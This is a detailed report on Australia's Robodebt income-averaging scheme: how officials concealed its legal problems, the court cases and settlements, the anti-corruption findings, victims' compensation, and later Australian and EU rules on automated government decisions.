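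DHS had meanwhile passed over a concern from one of its own lawyers, who in July had worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Jayson Ryman, one of the scheme's designers, wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". In December DHS staff recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%, which supports the figure Brogan reported. They also drafted a proposal for cabinet with a checklist stating that someone had assessed the legal risk and that no legislation was necessary. The anti-corruption commission found no evidence that a DHS lawyer had seen it.

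On 23 December Scott Morrison became minister for social services, and a week later he asked Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending. The weeks DSS had lost mattered because, by the time it objected, DHS was already writing averaging into a brief for Morrison.

### How averaging disappeared from the cabinet proposal

In January 2015 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, received strong internal advice against the proposal, and DSS sent its objections to Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager whose division had developed it. His staff drafted a reply, but he and they later accepted that it gave no sensible answer to the legal point. Withnell then rewrote the brief, although the plan itself had not changed. According to the Attorney-General's Department, he removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning", and the reference to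 needing new legislation.

The brief that Morrison signed on 20 February again mentioned legislation. It said that legislative change was necessary, but the royal commission found that a reader could not easily tell that averaging was the reason. On 26 February Wilson told her counterpart at DHS, Malisa Golightly, that her bottom line was that, without legislation, DHS could not change how it calculated income.

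Withnell met Kimber and another DSS manager, Paul McBride, the next day and told them more than once that the scheme would not use averaging. He also worked on a new version of the cabinet proposal, which promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Cabinet's spending committee approved it on 25 March, as one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio.

The number of planned reviews should have raised doubts about that promise. DHS still planned 866,857, the same number as in the brief to Morrison. At the old rate of about 20,000 a year, when officers rang employers, these would have taken 43 years. Withnell conceded to the anti-corruption commission that the costings assumed automatic averaging whenever somebody failed to reply.

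SBS reports that DHS consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful.

### Staff who noticed the change

After the 2015 pilot, in which most people never replied, DHS staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, the department's secretary. In November an official recorded that Withnell had said the brief was "not progressing to the Secretary". The royal commission could think of two explanations. Either Campbell had heard the results in conversation and preferred not to have them in writing, or officials were afraid to bring her bad news.

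Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, was concerned that the new process did not give staff the information they needed to investigate a discrepancy. She told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, and later her director, but nothing changed. A year later, while newspapers were covering the scheme, Campbell assured staff by email that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts.

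Taylor wrote to Campbell, the head of her department, the same day, 25 January 2017. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says Taylor thought somebody must be misleading Campbell and told her there had been "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months". Compliance officers were well placed to know this because they were the ones who had stopped asking employers for payroll records. The royal commission found that Campbell's assurance was false and that she failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Taylor retired that July. The Canberra Times reports that she had warned her superiors that the government was "stealing" from the most vulnerable.

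Campbell's assurance to staff was almost the same as the promise in the 2015 cabinet proposal. An official checking the assurance in 2017 would have found that promise in a document cabinet had approved.

### The public criticism of early 2017

DHS and its ministers mostly treated the press reports as a publicity problem. The department's spokesman gave standard responses, and the royal commission found that the people who approved them did not check whether they were accurate. One was that DHS had always used averaging as a last resort, which was true only until 2015.

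Alan Tudge, the human services minister, had DHS redesign the process in February 2017, and DHS paused averaging until August for people who had received a first letter but had not finished the review. Tudge would not reconsider averaging itself or the burden of proof, though the head of the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare group, had raised both with him. He believed the cabinet decision bound him. The royal commission accepted this but thought he could still have looked into the problems and taken them to a more senior minister.

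The commission was harsher about Tudge's use of the media. He used information about benefit recipients to distract from criticism and discourage it, which the commission called an abuse of power. By July 2017 he also knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

DHS came closest to answering the legal question honestly in the first week of January, when Campbell was on leave. Barry Jackson, acting in her place, had heard repeatedly that averaging was a long-standing practice, but on 6 January he asked for legal advice anyway. DHS had been running the scheme for 18 months without internal or external legal advice on whether it could lawfully use averaging in this way.

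DHS lawyers prepared a draft. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Lisa Carmody, the acting chief counsel, later agreed that they had not presented the argument as strong. Commissioner Holmes told her it was "really unconvincing". The royal commission found that Campbell had staff stop work on Jackson's request because she feared that the Ombudsman would learn the scheme was unlawful. The anti-corruption commission later cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct.

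Christian Porter, the minister for social services, was also covering for Tudge over the holidays and knew that the scheme averaged incomes. The royal commission thought he should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it had. The department still had the 2014 advice in its files.

### What DSS told the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in January 2017 and met DSS officials on 16 January, but none of them mentioned the 2014 advice. In February the Ombudsman's office asked in writing for any legal advice DSS had received on averaging. DSS replied on 23 February and again omitted the 2014 advice, which Wilson later accepted she had probably removed.

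The Ombudsman's office asked a second time. On 1 March DSS sent the 2014 advice together with a new internal one that supported averaging. The royal commission found that the new advice was wrong and that its author had been under pressure. DSS also sent an explanation of why the two differed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson knew three statements in it were misleading:

- DHS had adjusted its plans for averaging after DSS raised concerns in early 2015.
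- Because of this adjustment, DSS no longer thought the scheme needed legislation.
- The 2014 advice was about a different proposal.

DSS did not include the instructions its lawyer had received in 2014, which would have shown that the third statement was false.

In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was consistent with the law. The royal commission described the episode as the loss of one of the best opportunities to end Robodebt. The Ombudsman's office had known since 1 March that a government lawyer had once doubted the method, and it could have pressed for an independent opinion. But to do so, it would have had to disbelieve a deputy secretary of the department responsible for the law.

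### The consultants and the tax office

DHS hired the consultancy PwC in early 2017 to help with the scheme's operational problems. The contract included a final report. PwC had written most of it, and it was critical, but DHS paid the rest of the fee without ever receiving the report.

The royal commission concluded that in about June Campbell had told a PwC employee not to hand over the report, because she wanted to keep the Ombudsman from learning that the scheme was unlawful. The Ombudsman had already published its report by then, so this motive makes sense only if she expected further inquiries. In 2025 the anti-corruption commission required PwC to produce any record of such an instruction, and none of the eight documents PwC supplied contained one.

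Robodebt could not run without the tax office's data, which gave the tax office unusual leverage. In 2017 one of its directors, Tyson Fawcett, asked DHS to "cease and desist" from using the data until it could give an assurance about how it was using them. The programme continued at DHS's insistence, according to InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022).

### How DHS lost cases but kept the rule

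After an internal review, people could take a disputed debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal decisions. Appeals began at its first level, where a member reexamined the evidence and could set the debt aside. Shorten, then the minister responsible for Services Australia, told Parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that from 2016 the tribunal had made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis of averaging.

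Terry Carney, who had worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, made several of these rulings. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that he found recipients did not have to either supply payslips or accept a debt, and that averages were not strong enough evidence to prove a debt. Mason had predicted this outcome in 2014.

Each ruling helped only the claimant who brought the case, because first-level decisions did not bind DHS elsewhere. The hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other claimants' lawyers could not look them up. The losing side could appeal to the tribunal's second level, which published its decisions, and then, on a question of law, to the Federal Court, whose judgment would have settled the matter for everyone.

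People who won their cases had no reason to appeal, so only the government could take the question to a higher body. Carney said the government never appealed a ruling that a Robodebt debt was unenforceable. DHS cancelled or recalculated the debt in each case and kept averaging other people's incomes. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that the scheme survived numerous first-level decisions against it.

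A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive was. Suppose DHS loses a case over a debt of d dollars. If it accepts the ruling, it loses d. If it appeals and wins, it keeps d, but if it appeals and loses, it may have to give up averaging and all the savings S that depend on it. If q is the chance of losing, an agency that cared only about money would appeal when:

(1 − q) × d > q × S, or q < d ÷ (d + S)

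If appealing over a $2,000 debt put at risk the $1.1 billion in gross savings that DHS had promised cabinet, an appeal would make financial sense only if the chance of losing it was below about one in 550,000. Even a department that was almost certain of its legal position would do better to accept the original loss. The failure to appeal therefore does not prove that officials expected to lose.

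But the calculation omits that winning an appeal would have protected the scheme against every later challenge. Carney also said that DHS normally "rapidly appealed" when a ruling threatened a major policy. Its departure from that practice is stronger evidence of doubt than the lack of appeals alone.

Part of the explanation may be that nobody senior was reading the tribunal's decisions. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, told the royal commission that she had not read a key ruling or the 2014 legal advice. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The staff had other work, but they needed to read only the cases about averaging that DHS had lost. The royal commission recommended one system for alerting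 senior officials to significant first-level cases and another for publishing them.

### From the 2018 draft to the Solicitor-General

Carney's reasoning eventually reached the government another way, through an article he wrote. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that this article and another tribunal decision led DSS to seek outside advice from Clayton Utz. The firm's draft advice, delivered in August 2018, concluded that the law did not permit Robodebt's averaging.

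DSS never asked the firm to finalise its draft advice. Leaving advice in draft let officials treat a question as open after their own lawyers had answered it. Holmes thought the draft should have led DSS to suspend averaging, or at least to go straight to the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. Averaging continued for another 15 months. The royal commission recommended that departments either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not.

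In March 2019, a government solicitor told DHS that the scheme was probably unlawful. DHS had asked for the advice because Madeleine Masterton was challenging her debt in the Federal Court. DHS again dropped one person's debt but kept using averaging. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that dropping the debt avoided a hearing that would have ruled on averaging. In September, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, and in November the government stopped using it as the sole basis for debts.

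### Operation Myrtleford

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its 2023 report. The new agency at first decided not to investigate. Its inspector then found that the agency's head had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of the six, and a former High Court judge reconsidered the decision. The resulting investigation, Operation Myrtleford, heard from more than 40 witnesses and reported on 11 March 2026.

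| Person | Royal commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Withnell, DHS general manager | Deliberately misled cabinet in 2015 | Serious corrupt conduct, for deliberately misleading DSS |
| Serena Wilson, DSS deputy secretary | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct, for the same reason |
| Catherine Halbert, DSS group manager | Knowingly took part in misleading the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
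| Annette Musolino, DHS chief counsel | Dishonestly withheld advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of DHS | Took part in misleading cabinet, stopped legal advice and told PwC not to deliver its report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister | May have known the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly failed to ask | No corrupt conduct |

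The two bodies disagreed even about Withnell. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he always intended averaging to be central to the scheme and that he lied about this to Kimber and McBride. But it was not satisfied that he meant to mislead cabinet, because his staff might by then have persuaded him that the scheme needed no legislation. This is a fine distinction, because ministers received the same promise of "no change" that had deceived DSS, and that promise was false whether or not averaging was legal.

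Withnell said he had been exhausted and under relentless pressure from Golightly, and his lawyers argued that he had acted on her instructions. Golightly died before the royal commission began, so she could not give her own account. The anti-corruption commission accepted that she had put unreasonable pressure on staff and that the circumstances might make Withnell less morally culpable, but it said Australian law has no general defence of following orders.

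Both bodies accepted that Wilson did not know in March 2015 that DHS would go ahead with averaging, but they judged her later conduct more harshly. Kimber asked her in late 2015 and again in 2016 whether DSS should warn the minister that legislation might be necessary. The royal commission also found that she attended a presentation in March 2016 at which a DHS official showed slides about the averaging, and it rejected her evidence that she knew nothing of the averaging before January 2017. The anti-corruption commission criticised her for failing to check that DHS had kept its word.

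Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution as a result. The commission can compel people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against them in a criminal trial. The commission thought there was too little evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt without what each had admitted under questioning.

It cleared Morrison mainly because of how cabinet works. The spending committee held meetings of four to six hours over several weeks, and ministers relied on the finance department's summaries and gave little attention to the attached proposals. Officials had failed to note that legislation was necessary. Morrison denied ever saying that he wanted to avoid legislation, and no DHS or DSS official who gave evidence contradicted him. The royal commission had taken a stricter view. It thought he should have asked why the March proposal did not mention legislation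 when the February brief had.

Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the outcome vindicated him. He blamed DSS for withholding its advice and expressed sympathy for the victims. He also said implementation began after he had left the portfolio. This is true of the online system but not of the manual phase, which started in July 2015, before he became treasurer that September.

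The other three had also disputed the royal commission's account. Campbell said her failure to correct the cabinet proposal was an oversight. Musolino said she had relied on a colleague to collate her lawyers' advice and had not read a memo that exposed its weakness. The royal commission did not believe either of them, but the later investigation questioned all six people again and did not find that any of these three had acted corruptly.

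The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms and described the scheme as serious maladministration, which is not the same as corruption. It quoted Murphy, the Federal Court judge, who thought officials should have known better but said that proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing".

### A Dutch lawyer's memorandum

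Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, gave a similar warning in March 2017. She examined one of the group investigations into childcare agencies, concluded that the authority had acted wrongly and advised it to compensate the parents. Managers did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see her memorandum until 2020.

Palmen and Mason were both government specialists, and both were right. Mason was objecting to a plan, and DSS could have accepted his advice, risking only some embarrassment with DHS. Palmen was writing about families who had already lost their allowances, so to follow her advice, her managers would have had to admit fault and pay. Her advice was also narrower, because it concerned a few hundred families and would not have ended the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which the Council of State still supported. In late 2024 Palmen became the state secretary responsible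 for compensating the scandal's victims.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

Robodebt probably began with a sincere mistake about the law. Ryman and his manager were not lawyers, and the anti-corruption commission blamed their branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. Such a mistake explains less of what officials did after January 2015. If they were confident that averaging was legal, they could have argued the point with DSS, but they deleted the word instead. Withnell may have believed the plan was lawful and still lied to colleagues who would have blocked it.

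Deceit mattered most on two occasions. DSS would probably have held to Wilson's position if Withnell had told the truth in February 2015, and the Ombudsman might well have reached a different conclusion if Wilson had told the truth two years later. But officials did not need to lie to leave the Clayton Utz advice in draft or to accept a tribunal defeat without appealing.

Having two departments made all of this easier. On 22 October 2014 their heads signed an agreement promising "cooperative problem solving". Five days later Withnell rebuked a subordinate for sending DSS some figures about the proposal, complaining that "now we have given away control of it!" DSS knew the law but relied on DHS, which ran the scheme, to tell it what the scheme did, while DHS could say that the law was DSS's responsibility. But the objections passed from one department to the other in January 2015, so poor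 communication cannot fully explain the response.

The evidence on career motives is mostly about fear. One of the scheme's designers spoke of being afraid to deliver bad news, and Withnell described giving in to Golightly. There is much less evidence that anyone expected a promotion for keeping the scheme going. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer who objected to averaging, is suing the Commonwealth over mistreatment that she says followed her complaints to superiors and her part in the royal commission. Her case may add to the evidence, but her allegations were untested when the report appeared in July.

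Budget pressure seems to best explain the agencies' response in the later years. The government had already counted the savings, so a minister who stopped income averaging would have had to find the money elsewhere, and the royal commission found that stopping was "never an option" for DHS staff. Admitting the mistake also became more expensive over time. DSS could have rejected the idea in November 2014, before anyone had paid anything, but by the end the scheme had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

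## What the courts decided, what victims received and what the law now requires

The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone about two weeks before the Federal Court was due to hear a test case on the practice. Deanna Amato had brought the case with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the government conceded by letter days before the hearing. On 27 November 2019, the court made orders that both sides had agreed to.

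### The Amato orders

DHS had demanded $2,754 from Amato, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), though Whiteford gives a higher figure for the original debt. The department sent its letters to her old address, added a penalty when she did not reply and took her whole tax refund, which Carney (2019) puts at $1,709.87.

The government accepted that the debt, the penalty and the notice it had used to seize the refund were all unlawful. It also had to pay her legal costs and $92.06 in interest. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Robodebt is ‘Unlawful’, Federal Court rules* presents the wording of the orders as the judge's own findings, but the two sides had agreed on that wording, so the judge did not have to choose between competing arguments.

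The orders stated that the information DHS had could not satisfy an official that Amato owed the debt. Under the Social Security Act, such a debt exists only if somebody received a benefit they were not entitled to, so the official needs evidence of what the person earned in the fortnights when they claimed, which an annual total does not provide. The receptionist in the earlier example earned $26,000 in six months and owes nothing. A woman who earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year without telling DHS would have the same annual total on her tax record, but would owe nearly $6,800 for the same 13 fortnights on benefit. If either woman did not answer a letter, an official with only the tax record could not tell whether she owed anything.

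The orders concerned only Amato's debt, and they did not prevent DHS from asking her employers what she had earned and billing her for any real overpayment. Because the government had conceded, the court gave no reasoned judgment that the hundreds of thousands of other people with the same kind of debt could rely on.

### The first class action

Several of those people had begun a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, on 19 November 2019, the day the government announced it would stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts. By February 2020 the government no longer argued that averaging could establish a debt, but it still wanted to keep some of the money. It argued that some people had been overpaid, so refunds would give them money they were never entitled to. In May 2020 it gave up this position in practice by promising to refund everything it had collected on averaged debts.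 The parties settled on the first day of the trial, in November 2020.

Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and made a declaration that applied to the whole class. A debt decision was invalid if all of the following were true:

- The benefit depended on the person's income in each fortnight.
- The government assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported.
- Its only basis for this was tax data, with no evidence that the person had steady earnings and nothing else to support the assumption.
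- It had calculated the fortnightly figure by averaging the tax data over a longer period.

The third condition leaves room for averaging when there is evidence of steady pay, such as a contract with a fixed salary.

The government also agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs. This was small compared with the sums it had taken because refunds were already under way. What remained in dispute was mostly interest, for the time the government had held people's money. A barrister appointed to represent the class estimated this with the formula for simple interest:

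Interest = amount held × yearly rate × years

At 5.5%, the court's usual rate, interest on $721 million comes to about $40 million for one year and $119 million for three. Murphy therefore thought $112 million was near the top of the reasonable range. After legal costs of $8.4 million, but before distribution costs, that left an average of about $263 for each of the 394,000 people who qualified.

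Another 52,000 people had never paid anything towards their averaged debts, so they received no money, though the government cancelled the debts. About 202,000 more received nothing because their final debts were based on payslips or similar evidence. Their lawyers argued that these debts were tainted, because people had supplied the evidence only in response to Robodebt's letters. Murphy thought this argument would probably fail at trial, since the department had a separate legal power to demand the same documents.

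### Why the evidence did not show that officials knew

The class had also asked for exemplary damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. To support this claim, their lawyers alleged that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Murphy said Robodebt would be a "paradigm case" for such damages if the lawyers could prove this and that the government had owed people a duty of care.

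He doubted they could prove it. Neither side planned to call the ministers or officials as witnesses, so the allegation depended on government documents. Murphy assumed the lawyers had quoted the best of these documents in their written argument, and he did not think those showed actual knowledge. The law also required him to consider how serious and inherently unlikely the allegation was. He recalled the saying that a stuff-up is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

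He used the documents available in 2021 to judge the chances of a claim that the parties had agreed to drop. He did not find that the officials were innocent.

### New evidence and a second settlement

The royal commission published many thousands of documents, many of which the lawyers for the class had never seen. In September 2024, class members Nathan Knox and David Mandell asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They argued that no judge who had seen the new documents would have approved it. The government settled again after mediation in July 2025, before the court heard the appeal.

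In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026. With both sides' consent, he first set aside the orders that had approved the old agreement. He left in place the separate order containing the 2021 declaration.

The new documents supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong for which people can claim damages when an official abuses public power. As Beach explains it, a claimant has to prove four things:

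1. An official did something that was beyond their legal power.
2. The official did it while purporting to carry out public duties.
3. The official knew that it was unlawful and would probably cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both.
4. It did cause harm to the claimant.

The third element is usually the hardest to prove, but it is somewhat easier to prove than the allegation in the first case because reckless indifference is enough. An official who suspects that a scheme is illegal and goes ahead without caring whether it is may be liable even if nobody told them so. The claim also avoids the question of whether the government owed benefit recipients a duty of care, which had been a serious weakness in 2021.

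The claim concerned five senior officials, four at DHS and one at DSS. Beach thought if any of them had committed the wrong, it would have been easy to hold the government responsible, because they were doing their jobs and ministers had backed the scheme. He thought the case against the officials was clearly stronger from 2017, when the problems were well known, than in 2015.

### Which statements are findings

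Both judges wrote scathingly about Robodebt, but neither had tried the officials. In a settlement hearing, the judge decides whether the deal is fair, which involves estimating how a trial might have gone. Beach took much of his account of the facts from the royal commission's report, which he could use for that purpose even though it was hearsay.

| Statement | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Debts based only on averaged tax data were invalid | Court declaration, which the government had agreed to |
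| The government had no proper legal basis for these debts | Admitted by the government |
| Officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent | Alleged, but never tried |
| The case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017 | Beach's opinion of the claim's prospects |
| The scheme's authors acted in "contumelious disregard of individual rights" | Beach's opening remark |
| Ministers must understand the automated systems they impose on the public | Beach's personal observation at the end |

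In the same closing remarks, which create no legal duty, Beach said that automation makes moral hazard worse because ministers and departments can take large risks whose consequences fall on other people. He expected generative AI to bring much greater benefits than systems like Robodebt, but also greater complexity and risk.

No court has found that any of the five officials committed misfeasance. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which applied a different test, reported in March 2026 that only Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

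### What people receive

The second settlement is worth up to $548.5 million, in addition to the first. It includes $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for running the payment scheme and $13.5 million for legal costs. People can choose a fixed payment or have their losses assessed individually.

| Position | Fixed payment |
| --- | --- |
| Paid money towards an averaged debt, and more than any recalculated debt | $1,750, with no further proof |
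| Had an averaged debt but paid nothing, or owed at least as much as they had paid | $1,000, if they show that the debt caused them a loss |
| Had a debt calculated only from their own payslips or similar evidence | Nothing |
| Developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, to which a Robodebt had materially contributed | None, but they can have their claim assessed individually |

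An individual assessment can pay much more, with up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness and up to $20,000 for other non-financial harm, plus compensation for financial losses and, in some cases, aggravated damages. Beach expected the fund to cover these claims almost in full. Administrators estimate they will finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

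Omni Bridgeway, the company that financed the challenge, asked for 15% of the compensation, or $71.25 million. Beach allowed it $35 million. He accepted that probably nobody else would have paid for the case, but thought the company had taken less risk than its request implied. About $440 million is left for victims. If the administrators paid out all of it, the roughly 116,000 people registered at the time of the judgment would receive an average of about $3,800 each. Any money left over goes back to the government.

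The government paid the first settlement automatically to people whose bank details it had, but people had to register for the second. Someone who had lost money because they missed a letter from Centrelink could therefore miss the compensation in the same way. One objector pointed out that many victims were unlikely to realise they had to do anything. Beach acknowledged that many might struggle with any kind of bureaucracy, and he accepted late registrations, but he kept the requirement. About 34% registered.

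In September 2026 Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026, which deals with how the tax and benefit systems treat the compensation. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that recipients will pay no tax on the money and that it will not count in income tests. If it did count, people still on benefits could have lost some of them.

### One set of figures

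| Measure | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with averaged debts | About 433,000 | Murphy, June 2021 |
| Value of those debts | At least $1.763 billion | Murphy, June 2021 |
| Money taken | About $751 million, from 381,000 people | Murphy, June 2021 |
| Money refunded | $723.7 million by 13 April 2021 | Murphy, June 2021 |
| First settlement | $112 million | Murphy, June 2021 |
| Second settlement | Up to $548.5 million | Beach, June 2026 |
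| Net cost to the government, before the second settlement | About $565 million | Royal commission, July 2023 |

Beach repeats the first three figures, so they were still the accepted ones in 2026. The net cost is the $971 million the government spent on running and unwinding the scheme, minus the $406 million it is estimated to have saved. If the government pays the whole second settlement, the net cost will rise to about $1.1 billion. Refunds are not a further loss, because the government had no right to the money it returned.

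Other counts differ mainly because they cover different people. The class action had about 648,000 members, including the 202,000 whose final debts were based on real evidence and about 13,000 who had overpaid a debt that DHS later recalculated. Whiteford counts nearly 687,000 reviews that produced a debt, and one person could have several. For the second settlement, AAP reports about 125,000 people, while the judgment lists 116,000 registrations. Late registrations may explain some of the gap.

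In November 2020 Gordon Legal, the law firm running the class action, said the government was dropping about $398 million in debts, but subtracting the money taken from the value of the debts leaves just over $1 billion. The larger figure may include amounts that DHS had already removed when it reviewed people's debts, but the totals are not enough to confirm this.

### The harm

The debts caused harm that refunds did not fully repair. People who objected to the first settlement described financial hardship, severe anxiety and shame at being treated as cheats, and some described thoughts of suicide. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debts, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. There seems to be no reliable total. Beach refers to many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt, which is why the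 second settlement includes people bereaved by them.

The commission concluded that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair, probably illegal and cruel. The government could have prevented much of the later suffering by abandoning or drastically revising the scheme then.

### What Australian law requires now

Services Australia needs evidence of what a person earned in the relevant fortnights, or at least that their earnings were steady, before it can raise a debt. This requirement follows from the 1991 Act and already applied in 2015, but the courts made it much harder to ignore. A computer can still make the decision, because the law allowing automated social security decisions remains in force.

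The royal commission made two recommendations about automation in general. Recommendation 17.1 asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people should have a clear way to seek a review, that agencies should explain in plain language how their systems work, and that independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit these systems, including for fairness and bias.

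The government agreed in 2023 to consider such a framework, according to Brookes, in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. Progress since then has been slow:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| November 2024 | The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* asked the public for views |
| January 2025 | The consultation closed |
| August 2025 | The department was still considering whether to develop a framework |
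| July 2026 | The government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on one |
| September 2026 | Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill of her own |

The Attorney-General's Department describes the August 2025 position in *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, and Pollock (2026) reports the announcement in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*. The government took three years to go from agreeing to consider a framework to planning one.

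Chaney's bill is more specific. This account of its provisions comes from the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which may contain errors. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a decision, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and ensure that a person could override a high-risk system. They generally could not automate decisions that call for discretion. The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them, which would do much to meet both recommendations. It was still before Parliament in September, and bills from independent members rarely become law without the government's support.

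Australian Senate committees already check bills that authorise automated decisions, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026). They ask whether the computer would exercise discretion or make evaluative judgements, and whether fixed criteria would replace a decision on the merits of each case. Such a committee would probably have objected to a bill letting software decide whether somebody meant to lie, as Michigan's software did. But it would not have reviewed Robodebt, because DHS went ahead without a bill.

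Freedom of information law also requires agencies to publish information about how they operate. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, was still consulting on this duty in May through its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026).

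Disclosure of this kind would help a journalist or welfare group find out that a system exists, but it would help a claimant much less. Mr S, the security guard, needed to know that Centrelink would divide his yearly income by 26, and he was unlikely to look for that in a privacy policy. The disclosure duty also doesn't require anyone to check whether the calculation is lawful.

### What European law requires

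Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A demand to repay thousands of euros in benefits would clearly qualify. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government could use the last exception to automate benefit decisions, but it would have to pass a law and specify the safeguards.

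The main weakness of Article 22 is the word "solely". The article would have covered most OCI debts, since no official had looked at them. In the Dutch system an official handled every case the model selected, so the tax authority could have argued that Article 22 did not apply. The EU's Court of Justice made this argument harder in December 2023, when it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily when deciding whether to sign a contract. The Dutch model would still be a borderline case. Officials left the allowance unchanged or raised it in 37% of the childcare cases they reviewed, which suggests that the score did not settle the outcome.

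The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public authorities must assess a system's likely effect on fundamental rights before they use it. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

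These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in public benefits (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The Act would probably not have applied to Robodebt even if Australia had adopted it. It defines AI partly by a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's division of income by 26 was such a rule, as were MiDAS's logic trees. The Dutch risk model learned its weights from past cases, so it would almost certainly count as AI and face the strictest duties, although it probably did less financial damage than the repayment rule Dutch officials had to follow. *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform*, a response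 to the Australian consultation, argues that regulation of government decisions should not be limited to AI. The three scandals support that view, since a simple formula can do as much harm as a learned model if an agency applies it to enough people.

### Carney's argument that appeals do not reach systemic error

Most of these laws give individuals rights, such as the right to an explanation, a human decision-maker or a review. Terry Carney, the former tribunal member who ruled against averaging, argues that rights used by one person at a time do not correct an error built into a whole system.

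Few of the people billed by Robodebt appealed, and a successful appeal changed only that person's debt. Murphy counted about 29 tribunal decisions against income averaging made by the end of May 2017. The scheme eventually billed 433,000 people unlawfully.

Australian courts have repeatedly held that the government owes no duty of care when it makes social security decisions, partly because people can appeal. Murphy thought the class's negligence claim would probably fail, partly for this reason. A department can therefore avoid paying damages because people had a right to appeal, even when appeals did nothing to stop the error.

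Carney considers recommendation 17.2 more important than 17.1 because an auditor can examine a rule without waiting for somebody to complain. An auditor could also see the large number of small debts, which a single claimant could not. The Australian submission on automated decisions similarly says that reform has to address systemic problems as well as individual cases, and it criticises the government's consultation paper for neglecting enforcement.

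An individual arguably ended Robodebt. Amato challenged one debt, and the government gave up the method before the hearing. Class actions later used individual claims to win up to $660.5 million. Perhaps the appeal system needed only a quicker way to get a test case to a court whose ruling would bind the department.

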